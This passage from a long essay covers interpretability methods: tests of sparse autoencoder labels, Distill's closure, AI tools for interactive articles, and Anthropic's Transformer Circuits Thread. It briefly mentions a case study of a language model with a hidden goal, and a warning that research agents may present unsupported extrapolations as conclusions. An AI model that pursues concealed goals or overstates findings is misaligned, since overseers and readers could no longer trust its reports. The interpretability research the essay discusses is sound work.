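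Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. The model places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the collection. As with saliency maps, the structure is real, but it comes largely from the text and the overall geometry rather than from the chosen neuron.

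The results depended partly on the annotators. One found patterns in 56% of the cases they judged, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per case. The 14% for random sets is also a reason for caution when browsing a large catalogue. At that rate, a thousand meaningless entries would include about 140 that two people agreed were meaningful.

### Tests on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have repeated the random comparison on newer models than BERT, using sparse autoencoders, with similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then labelled the features and used the labels to predict which text would activate each feature. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the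 trained models, particularly when the models were large.

Features from random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. Someone reading through the entries might well notice this difference, which the standard score doesn't capture. This supports Olah and Jermyn's distrust of metrics and is a point in favour of browsing.

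A second comparison is less encouraging for people who browse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted how the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. The labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 with ordinary training, and the features still looked meaningful, with labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The features also did about as well as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of editing the model's answers, for example making it place Paris in Japan while still saying that its inhabitants speak French.

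This control was less random than it sounds, because training could still change the directions a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing scores for the same type of autoencoder fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6, which is still surprisingly high.

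In a separate experiment with artificial data, the researchers knew all 3,200 true features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A catalogue can therefore have good scores and readable entries and still miss most of the features it was meant to list.

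### Labels as predictions

A label is a prediction about inputs nobody has looked at yet, so researchers can test it. *SAGE* (2025) uses two tests. In one, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and each counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. In the other, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to text set aside for testing.

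*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method had labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label was wrong, but it fit the examples that did activate the feature because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

Top examples can't reveal this kind of error because they show only text on which the feature is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for it by having language models write text resembling a feature's examples, without using a label, and checking whether the feature responded. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to respond, even though people confirmed that the new text was similar. On average, features in larger autoencoders responded less reliably, so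 a longer catalogue may have less trustworthy entries.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up features. Karne chose features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian and had labels describing its content. In one deep layer of the model, these features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of Serbian translations. One labelled "Olympic athletes" did not respond to a sentence about a skier in Serbian Cyrillic. The choice of features favoured English and Russian, which exaggerates the gap. Comparing the two Serbian alphabets is fairer, since converting one to the other changes only the letters. The features missed 25.6% of sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic, and the labels give no sign of these failures.

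A label that predicts a feature's activity well may still not distinguish it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The usual tests can't detect this because they only measure how well a label fits its own feature, not whether it fits others equally well. McCann suggests giving a judge two texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a similar feature, and checking whether the label helps the judge tell them apart.

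The overlap in this collection is probably unusual. The features came from two models and many layers, and a large share of them concerned grammatical number, so some shared labels are harmless. But a researcher who searches a catalogue for "plural nouns" and takes the first result may still get the wrong feature.

### Which claims browsing can settle

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and graded the evidence for different kinds of claim. They count a label backed only by selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts how the feature responds to new text, and stronger if the label also holds up on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By that standard, most catalogue entries are hypotheses, and how much a reader can conclude from browsing depends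 on the claim.

| Claim | Is browsing enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The network contains an organized pattern | Yes, if neither the method nor the data could have produced it | A comparison with random weights, if there is any doubt |
| A label is too narrow | Usually, since one clear counterexample will do | A check that the counterexample isn't a fluke |
| Most entries are interpretable | No | A random sample, and judges who don't know which entries are real |
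| A feature responds to a certain thing in general | No | New inputs, near misses and other datasets |
| The network uses a feature for a certain task | No | Interventions with controls |

Browsing is much better at refuting a label than at confirming one, as the spoon did for unit 143 and "dogs' heads".

Claims about what a network uses are the furthest from anything a reader can see. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a whale, as Carter and colleagues did, tests how the network responds to the picture but not which units are responsible. For that, researchers have to change the features themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend replacing the activations h with

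h + D(z′ − z),

where z lists the original feature activities, z′ lists the edited ones, and D turns a change in features into a change in activations. This leaves untouched the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If researchers simply swapped in the autoencoder's output, they would lose that part as well and couldn't tell which change had caused the effect.

Even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by sending a signal through a pathway the model hadn't been using. The opposite error can occur when two pathways do the same job, because removing one may change nothing even though the model normally relies on it.

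## Why Distill stopped: the case for and against a journal

Readers can't run experiments like these while they browse a catalogue, so they rely on someone else to have run them. In most fields, a journal's reviewers are partly responsible for checking that a paper's evidence supports its claims. Distill had reviewers too, but by July 2021 its editors doubted that running it as a journal made sense.

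By then the name Distill referred to a journal, a format and a template, and only the journal stopped. The journal had editors and reviewers and could reject submissions. The format is the interactive article, which people had made before Distill existed and kept making afterwards. The template is free code that gives any web page Distill's layout, with citations, footnotes and equations. *The Distill Template* adapts the design for technical blogs, and ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a large machine learning conference, gives authors a sample post in the Distill style with instructions for embedding interactive figures.

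### An adapter for unusual work

The editors had founded the journal as what they called an adapter between traditional and online publishing. Their theory of how it would help ran roughly as follows:

1. Explanations, interactive articles and visualizations are valuable, but their authors get little academic credit because such work doesn't look like a scientific publication.
2. A peer-reviewed journal can publish it in a form that universities and employers recognize.
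3. Its authors will then get credit for it.
4. With more credit on offer, people will make more of it.

Much of Distill's formal structure served this theory. It had an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and Nielsen wrote at the launch that appearing in Google Scholar would help authors receive academic credit. Distill's submission rules barred articles that closely resembled work published elsewhere, partly because the editors didn't want people to see a Distill article as a blog post accompanying the real paper. The editors also accepted that high standards would mean rejecting some good work. Neither policy would have been much use to them if they had only wanted more clear explanations.

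In the editorial "Distill Hiatus", Distill's editors gave two reasons for no longer believing the theory. First, publication in Distill hadn't much changed how institutions judged an article. Open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were unmoved even when it appeared in a journal. Second, authors were held back less by the lack of a venue than by the difficulty of the work. Interactive articles took a lot of effort, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills to make one.

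Olah expanded on both points the following month in a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He said a journal's name had turned out to make a big difference only to a small group of institutions in the middle. Even if a tutorial counted as a full paper, he said, it might take five times the effort, so anyone who wanted credit would do better to write ordinary papers. The people who made interactive articles already had a strong personal urge to do so, and he thought a journal could add little to it.

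These were the impressions of people who had run the journal, and nobody had compared the careers of authors who published in Distill with those of similar authors who didn't. The trial was also small, with only a dozen papers in the journal's first two years. Promotion committees change slowly, and they had little reason to change for so few papers. The argument about effort is stronger because it would hold even if every university had accepted Distill from the start.

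The first round of the journal's prize for clear explanations drew 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, when Distill had published only 12 papers. This suggests that many people were explaining machine learning but few were producing the kind of article Distill published, though the prize money may have motivated some of the submissions.

### What the editors' time bought

In "Distill Update 2018", Distill reported 2.9 million page views from about a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily publish only influential ones.

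The editors had also given authors a lot of help with diagrams, writing and structure. This could take them 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of their regular jobs. At 80 hours each, 12 papers would have taken 960 hours, or about 3.5 seconds for each of a million readers. If the editing saved the average reader four seconds, it saved the field time overall. But a few volunteers put in all those hours for other people's benefit, much as authors do when they explain their work carefully.

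The editors tried to limit this work in August 2018. Distill stopped mentoring authors and considered only complete articles, which it judged as they stood. It also set up a procedure for conflicts of interest, in which a researcher without close ties to the authors would serve as acting editor. Until then, the team had found such researchers through its steering committee, with much help from the researcher Ian Goodfellow.

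Distill's worksheet for reviewers has eleven scores from 1 to 5: one for the significance of the work, five for communication, and five for correctness and integrity. The last group covers how well the article supports its claims, whether it examines its limitations and how easily someone could replicate the results. Reviewers could also count a new interface or a better explanation as a contribution, which suited catalogues because they often have no benchmark result to report. But the worksheet has no question about checking a sample of entries from a large catalogue, so a catalogue could score well on the entries its article discussed even if many of the others were wrong.

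### Mentors, judges and authors

Even 960 hours over two years is only about half a year of full-time work. That figure excludes rejected submissions and ordinary reviewing, but the hours probably weren't the whole problem. In 2021 the editors attributed much of the burnout to conflicting goals.

An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to accept or reject the result. In 2018 the editors called these dual roles "paralyzing", and some authors had faced slow and indecisive reviews. The help often came too late, after the author had settled the foundations of the article. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered co-authorship. That would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but it would have given the editor a stake in a decision that was supposed to be independent.

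The few people with the right skills tended to both write for Distill and edit it, and the journal later invited some of its authors to become editors. Critics saw this overlap as a kind of corruption, and the team avoided publishing several editors' articles that it thought readers would have valued.

The conflict of interest was particularly awkward for catalogues, because Olah or Carter, both editors, had helped write each of Distill's main ones. If Distill had barred its editors from publishing in the journal, it would have lost most of its best-known catalogues.

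The team's standards added to the strain. For early articles, volunteers often spent 50 hours or more bringing a submission up to the quality they wanted, about as much work as writing a short article. They had never decided how much they owed the people who submitted. By 2021 they were tired, and review had become slower and more like an ordinary journal's. They doubted that the review process was still worth the authors' time.

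In January 2020, Sam Greydanus published a post about writing the Distill article *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, which explains how an AI agent can learn to estimate future rewards. Greydanus reread a textbook, watched a course of lectures, spent a lot of time at a whiteboard and threw away the whole draft a couple of times. Greydanus advised prospective authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both for writing and for review, but still recommended the experience, and often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers.

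The post also thanks the editors for spending a lot of time on teaching. This was 17 months after Distill dropped its mentoring policy, so the editors had kept mentoring anyway, unless the article was submitted under the old policy. Greydanus later helped draft the editorial announcing the hiatus.

Greydanus's "twice as long" is much lower than Olah's "five times". Olah was talking about tutorials in general, perhaps loosely, and Greydanus might have taken longer without the editors' help. But if two is nearer the truth, writing a Distill article meant giving up one ordinary paper. Some researchers might have done that for proper credit, so the editors may have given up on incentives a little too easily.

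### Was it a real journal?

Publishing professionals had objected to the editors' articles three years before the hiatus. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), Kent Anderson, a former publisher of several medical and scientific journals, came close to dismissing Distill as a corporate vanity project. Anderson counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 had been editors. The figure of 12 is misleading because it counts three people once for each article they co-wrote, and one of them became an editor only after his paper appeared. The complaint still holds, though, because Olah alone was an author of six of the ten articles.

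Anderson also disputed the founders' description of Distill as an independent organization. There seemed to be no record of it as a legal entity, and Google owned its web address. Anderson had emailed the editors and an adviser but received no reply. Anderson suspected that Google wouldn't acknowledge the journal because publishers have legal liabilities that platforms avoid, but offered no direct evidence.

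The proposed remedy was for Distill to separate from Google and add an editorial board and a management layer. A commenter on the article gave a practical reason for such formality. The commenter was trying to help someone who alleged plagiarism by a technology company's in-house journal, but could find no one at the company who would deal with the matter. Distill did eventually list an address for ethics complaints in its rules.

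The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes replied that the Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocate for publishing companies. He thought people already took Distill seriously, so scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. Distill's readership and citations support his view. But Downes didn't address the problem that a popular journal can still let its editors' friends decide whether to publish its editors' papers. The 2021 editorial doesn't really address it either, since the editors mainly replied that each critic was probably outnumbered by happy readers who said nothing.

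Distill's best answer was its public review record, which showed sceptics the reviewers' objections and the authors' responses. Anderson also found this intriguing. The record gives outsiders something to judge the reviewers by, though it doesn't prove that they were independent. Many journals with large editorial boards don't provide this.

### Would paid editors have saved it?

Paying editors would have solved part of the problem. An editor working 1,600 hours a year could spend 80 hours on each of 20 articles, which is more articles than Distill published in its first two years. With two editors, one could have mentored an author while the other judged the result.

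But paying editors wouldn't have reduced the authors' own work. Distill told authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. If few researchers had that much time, paid editors would have had few submissions unless they wrote the articles themselves, which would have made Distill look even more like a house magazine. Suitable editors would also have been hard to find, since most people who could do the job already had research careers. The founders had considered handing Distill over but thought much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" they wanted to preserve. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something better.

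A new journal is trying something close to the professional model. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, it started in 2026 with philanthropic funding, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, so the people who run the organization don't decide which papers to accept. A member of its advisory board can act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors. Distill had almost none of this structure. It is too early to know whether it prevents burnout, and the new journal's announcement doesn't mention mentoring authors on Distill's scale.

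It wouldn't be much use to people who make catalogues, either. A submission's main claim should still matter after the "deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and an inventory of InceptionV1's features could hardly meet that test. The editors also reject without review any interpretability paper that only reports findings about a model, unless it makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. This rule is reasonable for a journal about theory, since pictures and labels can easily mislead, but it excludes the descriptive work that Distill was unusually willing to publish.

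### What self-publication loses

When Distill's editors closed the journal, they recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, as several research groups now do. They saw benefits in peer review, which can filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups deal with one another's criticism, but they doubted that journals were the best way to get them. Most papers interest only a handful of researchers, who are also the people asked to review them, so Distill's editors wanted to save the effort of reviewing for important or controversial work.

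Distill invited other researchers to write articles responding to one much-debated paper. Some spent months on their responses. The editors concluded that reviewers will work far harder when they think a review matters and think other researchers will see it as a contribution.

The history of feature visualization supports them. Borowski and colleagues tested the pictures on human participants three years after Distill published the method, and Geirhos and colleagues built their deceptive networks three years after that. Distill aimed to finish peer review in roughly one to three months, and no unpaid reviewer could have done such substantial research in that time. However, nobody has to do such testing after publication, and other researchers may rely on a catalogue for years before anyone does.

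The editors thought that informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments, was often faster and more useful than journal review. That is probably true for people at large laboratories, who have knowledgeable colleagues, but a newcomer working alone may have nobody to ask. Readers usually can't see the colleagues' comments, and authors can ignore them. At Distill, an editor could refuse to publish until the author had dealt with a problem. Readers could also raise problems after publication, and the journal could display a serious one in the margin if the author did nothing about it. A note like that would be useful next to a catalogue entry with a wrong label that other people are copying.

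Distill also gave teams from several institutions a neutral place to publish, but this is easier to replace. The editors noted that the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had used the Distill template to build a standalone site for each article, separate from any author or employer.

### How much of the effort AI removes

If effort was the main obstacle in 2021, it should matter less now that AI can write the code. Systems that do this have appeared quickly since 2025, and tests show which parts of the work they have made easier.

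*Demonstrating ViviDoc* gives Distill's articles as examples of work that can take days or weeks. In its system, one AI agent plans a document, another writes the text and code, and a third checks the result. For each figure, the plan lists the variables, what appears on the screen, how the figure responds to the reader, and what the reader should notice. In a figure about π, for example, the reader drags a slider to set a circle's radius between 0.5 and 5. The circumference and diameter change, but their ratio stays at about 3.14159. An author can change any part of the plan before the system writes any code.

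Three experts rated AI-made documents on ten topics without knowing how each had been made. On a scale of 1 to 5, documents made with a plan scored 4.00 for quality of interaction and 4.17 for content, compared with 2.40 and 2.07 for those the same model wrote from a single prompt. No person had edited either set, so the planning seems to account for most of the difference. The test was small and a single prompt is a weak baseline, but the model could write the code in both cases, so deciding what the figure should do was evidently a large part of the difficulty. *ViviDoc* (2026), a fuller paper on the system, similarly argues that an agent without a plan has to guess what the author intends and fills the gaps with its own preferences.

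Other systems start from a finished paper. *PaperVoyager* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a PDF into a working interactive website with no human help. In tests on 19 topics, existing models did reasonably well at reading papers and writing code as separate tasks, but their complete websites often had crude interactions or missing parts, or behaved differently from the mechanism in the paper.

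A website that behaves wrongly is the most serious of these faults, and the benchmark might not catch it. Most of the score depends on whether the website's modules match a checklist, based on comments the model wrote in its own code. The rest depends on whether random clicks and drags produce a visible, plausible change. A simulation with the wrong mathematics could score well on both. Dai and colleagues used AI to draft the code for their own reference websites, but had experts choose what to show and then correct the behaviour by hand. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), a similar test on scientific web applications, also relies on experts to pick the mechanisms worth exploring and specify how the controls should behave.

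Automatic judges of interactive figures are still unreliable. *Evaluating Interactivity* covers 2,497 AI-generated explorable explanations of 127 computing concepts. Its method uses a model to map the states a reader can reach and the actions that connect them, then compares this map with an ideal one. On a balanced sample, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of interactivity, compared with 0.53 for an AI judge that could see the page. Ordinary software tests had a correlation of −0.60, so pages that passed more of them tended to be rated less interactive. On a second sample, which the paper calls biased, the method's correlation fell to 0.21.

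Most of the models that produced those explanations were small or old, and even the ones Dai and colleagues tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Broken code and clumsy layouts are probably much rarer now. Better models should also make fewer mistakes about the mechanism a paper describes, but an author still has to find the remaining mistakes.

A figure is easier to check when its results come from a source known to be correct. The worked examples in *Explorable Proofs* come from running the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. An AI model translates the proof into Lean, but the examples don't depend on explanations it improvises. Catalogues of network features can have the same advantage, because their figures can take activations and weights directly from the network. An AI-written page might still show the wrong unit or label it badly,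 but a program could at least confirm that the numbers were right.

AI can also make simpler web pages for papers. *Paper2Web* (2025) presents a system that turns papers into interactive websites, and *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) has AI agents and a person build a paper's web page together. For its analysis, *Paper2Web* collected 10,700 papers that already had homepages. Their authors didn't need a journal to publish these pages, which fits the Distill editors' view that venues weren't the main obstacle, although an ordinary project page takes far less work than a Distill article.

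Some newer systems let readers use a paper's methods directly. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes agents that answer questions about a paper and run its code on request. It warns that these agents must respect the limits of the original method and not present unsupported extrapolations as conclusions. An agent that fails to do this could mislead readers who have no easy way to notice, as could an interactive figure that departs from its paper.

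The time this saves depends on how an author would have spent the 100 hours. Greydanus drew diagrams in Illustrator and programmed demonstrations in JavaScript, and AI can now do much of that work. It is less clear how much AI helps with the whiteboard sessions and abandoned drafts that Greydanus used to work out what to say. If, for illustration, drawing and coding took half of the 100 hours and AI cut that half to five hours, the article would take 55 hours, only five more than Greydanus's comparison implies for a conference paper. AI speeds up conference papers too, so the gap may not close that far.

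If the gap in effort between an interactive article and an ordinary paper becomes much narrower, academic credit will matter more than the editors thought in 2021, because an author will no longer have to give up writing a second paper to make an interactive article. The editors' doubts about whether a journal can provide that credit would still apply. A new Distill would also get more submissions and need more people to judge them.

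Making interactive articles easier to produce helps catalogues less than other kinds, because most of the work in a catalogue is interpreting the entries and checking the interpretations.

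## Self-published series: the Transformer Circuits Thread and other successors

Anthropic's interpretability team has published its work without a journal since December 2021, five months after Distill closed, in a series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The name combines transformers, the type of network behind language models, with Distill's Circuits thread. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who founded Distill, co-wrote one of the new series' best-known articles with 25 other people.

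On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team says it thinks interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, and gives the activation atlas as a striking example. "Previously we would have submitted to Distill," the team writes, but with the journal on hiatus it copied David Ha, who simply made websites for research projects. Its example is *World Models*, a 2018 article about an AI agent that practises inside its own simulation of a game.

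Each of Ha's sites was a neutral venue for a single article, whereas Anthropic's team put a whole research programme on one site. That site mentions possible collaborations with other institutions on its home page, but it is clearly Anthropic's own venue.

### A thread compared with a journal

A self-published thread is a series of linked articles that a research group posts on its own website as the work proceeds. Distill's Circuits thread also appeared in instalments, but it was part of a journal, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has no outside editor to do this.

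| | Distill | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Editors, who could reject a submission | The team that did the work |
| Who reviews | Reviewers the journal found, on a public record | Colleagues, and outsiders the authors invite |
| Who pays | Volunteer editors and the authors' employers | Anthropic |
| How fast it appears | After review, which was meant to take one to three months | When the team decides it is ready |
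| What counts as finished | An article the editors have accepted | Whatever the authors choose to call a paper |

The most important difference between Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread is probably who pays for the work. Distill's editors burned out after spending hundreds of unpaid hours on other people's articles, while Anthropic's researchers make their figures as part of their jobs.

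Authors who publish their own work can decide when it appears. Distill's editors pointed out that authors have the most at stake in ordinary review but little say in it, and that reviewers and editors don't share their hurry. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the site's announcements, lists 54 items posted between December 2021 and July 2026, including 4 in 2022 and 19 in 2025. The count includes some software, a set of exercises and two notes hosted on another Anthropic site, so it isn't comparable with Distill's count of papers.

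### Long articles and lab-meeting notes

Nineteen of the 54 items are short notes called "Circuits Updates". The team describes them as monthly, but they came out in about half of the months from May 2023 (the first) to June 2026 (the nineteenth).

In January 2024 and again in September 2025, Anthropic's team asked readers to treat an update like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". The team expects to publish more on some of the ideas, while others are minor points it will probably never write up.

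The September 2025 update, from Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee, is typical. An earlier article had reported that a language model uses many of the same features for a text and its translation. The researchers measure this by dividing the number of features active for both texts by the number active for either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the English and French versions each activate 100 features and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Jermyn and Gurnee noticed that the overlap rises with the length of the text. The extra matches might be spurious, or the model might represent the meaning more fully as it processes more text.

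To find out, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more, though they aren't longer on average. When the authors paired *unrelated* sentences, the last ones overlapped less than the first ones. Both results fit the second explanation, which they admit they had favoured from the start.

The note would be too minor for most journals, but it qualifies a result within six months of publication. Updates are also a good place to report failures, such as the tanh penalty, which improved the team's metrics but made its features harder to interpret. The main risk is that readers will cite informal remarks, like those made in a lab meeting, as established findings. The team can ask readers not to do this but can do little else to prevent it.

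### Ten case studies of one model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of the Thread's long articles, studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. It presents ten case studies, on subjects including addition, rhyming poems, medical diagnosis and a model with a hidden goal.

They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for many of the model's neurons. For each prompt, they calculated an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its lines show how much each node raises or lowers the others. They removed the weak nodes and lines, grouped related features by hand, and redrew the result as a simple diagram.

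Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A direct route also runs from Dallas to Austin. To test the diagram, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

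A newcomer can follow that diagram in a minute. An interactive version of the full graph appears beside it, in the same interface the team uses for its own research. Lindsey and colleagues say that the interface takes time to learn, but that readers can follow the article without it. They found it essential for their own work because the raw graphs weren't particularly useful without an interface, and they count theirs among their most important contributions. They report that a trained user can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within an hour or two.

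Distill's figures often had to both explain a result and provide the evidence for it. Here a drawing explains the result, and readers can examine the evidence in the working research tool. This largely avoids Andy Matuschak's objection that figures made for communicating are weaker than those made for research. But the tool takes far more effort to use than a slider, and if the visitors in Conlen's logs are any guide, very few people will spend an hour with it.

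The diagram simplifies the model in three ways: the stand-in features don't reproduce the model exactly, the graph omits weak connections, and the diagram merges many features into a few boxes. Readers who open the graph can check the merging. For instance, one feature in the "Texas" box responds to text about law and government in Texas, which the label doesn't show. Checking the other two simplifications requires access to the model.

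Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a "biased sample". In the poetry study, features for a rhyming word such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggests planning. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the features they had didn't capture the planning.

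The article is therefore a selection of examples rather than a catalogue. It shows that certain mechanisms exist, but a reader can't use it to look up what the other features do, or conclude anything from a mechanism being missing from it.

### What the drawings cost, and what Anthropic gets for them

Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of the companion methods article, *Circuit Tracing*, described the work in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The team ran and checked the experiments, then drew each diagram individually, starting on a whiteboard and ending in JavaScript. Colleagues with long experience in data visualization built tools so that other researchers could make their own diagrams, but Ameisen still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows".

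One of the hosts suggested a month of work. Ameisen thought this release was unusually large because it combined a very long methods paper with ten case studies. A later update to one of the cases took perhaps a few days, including the experiment, although Ameisen hadn't worked on that update. The interactive graph viewer took much more work than the drawn diagrams. Ameisen also thought that researchers elsewhere could do without the "full fancy render", and the team has released the viewer's code for them.

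Ameisen justified the effort by describing a team meeting where someone asked who had joined at least partly because they found one of these papers so compelling. Ameisen shyly raised a hand and was surprised to see every other hand go up.

The story is decent evidence that the articles help Anthropic recruit, but it doesn't show whether readers understood more than they would have from a PDF. The people in the room had read the papers and joined the team, so the group excluded anyone who found the articles baffling or gave up halfway. Interpretability is also a small field, so most applicants would have read the team's work in whatever form it appeared. The question didn't distinguish between the figures and the findings, and people were answering in front of colleagues who had made the papers.

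It suggests why a company might pay for work that Distill's volunteers couldn't sustain. If a month spent on diagrams attracts one good researcher, the employer has probably recovered its costs. A volunteer editor didn't get that benefit from improving a stranger's article.

Some readers outside Anthropic like the format too. Willison (2025), in *27th March 2025*, a post on a programmer's link blog, welcomed the two articles as web pages with interactive diagrams instead of PDFs, though this is one enthusiast's opinion.

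### How interactive the recent articles are

The Thread was still publishing interactive work in 2026. In May it introduced HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads. In July it published a much larger article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a small part of a model's internal activity works somewhat like the thoughts that people can put into words.

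Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that the activity at one point in the network makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. They average it over a thousand prompts, and over the current and later positions in each text. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step then gives a ranked list of words.

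This produces one list for every word of the text at every layer, which is too much to print. The article includes a version of the team's research viewer, with a table of the top word for each word of the text at each layer. Readers can hover over a cell to see more, or pin a word and follow its rank through the layers. On the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the table includes words such as "halfway" and "done", though neither is in the prompt or the model's answer. Other examples are in a separate viewer.

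This is details on demand, and it works much as it did in the activation atlas. But the article has at least 88 figures, and most of the argument rests on illustrations and charts that would work in print. The September 2025 update needs only text and plots. In the recent articles, interactivity mainly lets readers explore the researchers' evidence, while prose and drawings provide the explanation. Using interactivity this way seems sensible, given the weak evidence that adding it helps people learn.

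### Comments in place of review

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticizes the July article partly for how it was published. It argues that the difference between press releases and research is getting "thinner and thinner" and that the paper was too big for a commentator to address fully in good time. Anthropic released a post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on the same day as the article.

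Distill also had no word limit, so long articles aren't unique to self-publishing. But a journal's reviewers would have worked through the article before the public heard about it. Anthropic instead showed drafts to outsiders and published some of their responses in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

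Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the article. The theory holds that people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace in the brain, and that entry is abrupt. In the first draft of their remarks, they objected that nobody had shown such an all-or-nothing switch in the language model. The authors then added an experiment with ambiguous evidence, in which early layers represented the ambiguity and later ones quickly settled on one reading. The neuroscientists had also thought that 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot for a workspace, and a further analysis reduced these to about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache put their remarks on the later results in italics, so readers can see what changed.

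Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness and welfare were less persuaded. They saw signs of a single, unified stream of accessible thoughts but weren't convinced that one exists.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the findings with two junior collaborators. They built the lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of a thousand. The tests on translation and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda said might have been due to mistakes by the team or a weaker model. On questions that need two facts, changing the final answer inside the network always worked better than changing the intermediate step, so that test didn't support the article's account. Nanda was still convinced of the central claim.

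This was more demanding than most journal review, because reviewers rarely rebuild a method on another model before publication and Nanda works for a competitor. It also fits the Distill editors' advice to concentrate reviewing on important or controversial papers. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have blocked the article's publication.

Most items in the Thread get less scrutiny. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people, some of whom worked at Anthropic, for comments on a draft of their 2025 article. The 35 include Yoshua Bengio and Liv Gorton, who had found some of InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. Readers can't see what these people objected to, whereas Distill's public record would have shown the objections and the replies.

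A good reviewer might have questioned the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, for example. When they suppress a feature, their technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Effects before that layer are therefore bound to match the graph, so they are not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers explain this in a note and rely mainly on changes in the model's answers, which don't have this problem. Readers were lucky that the researchers knew about this weakness and chose to disclose it.

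### Models that readers can't run

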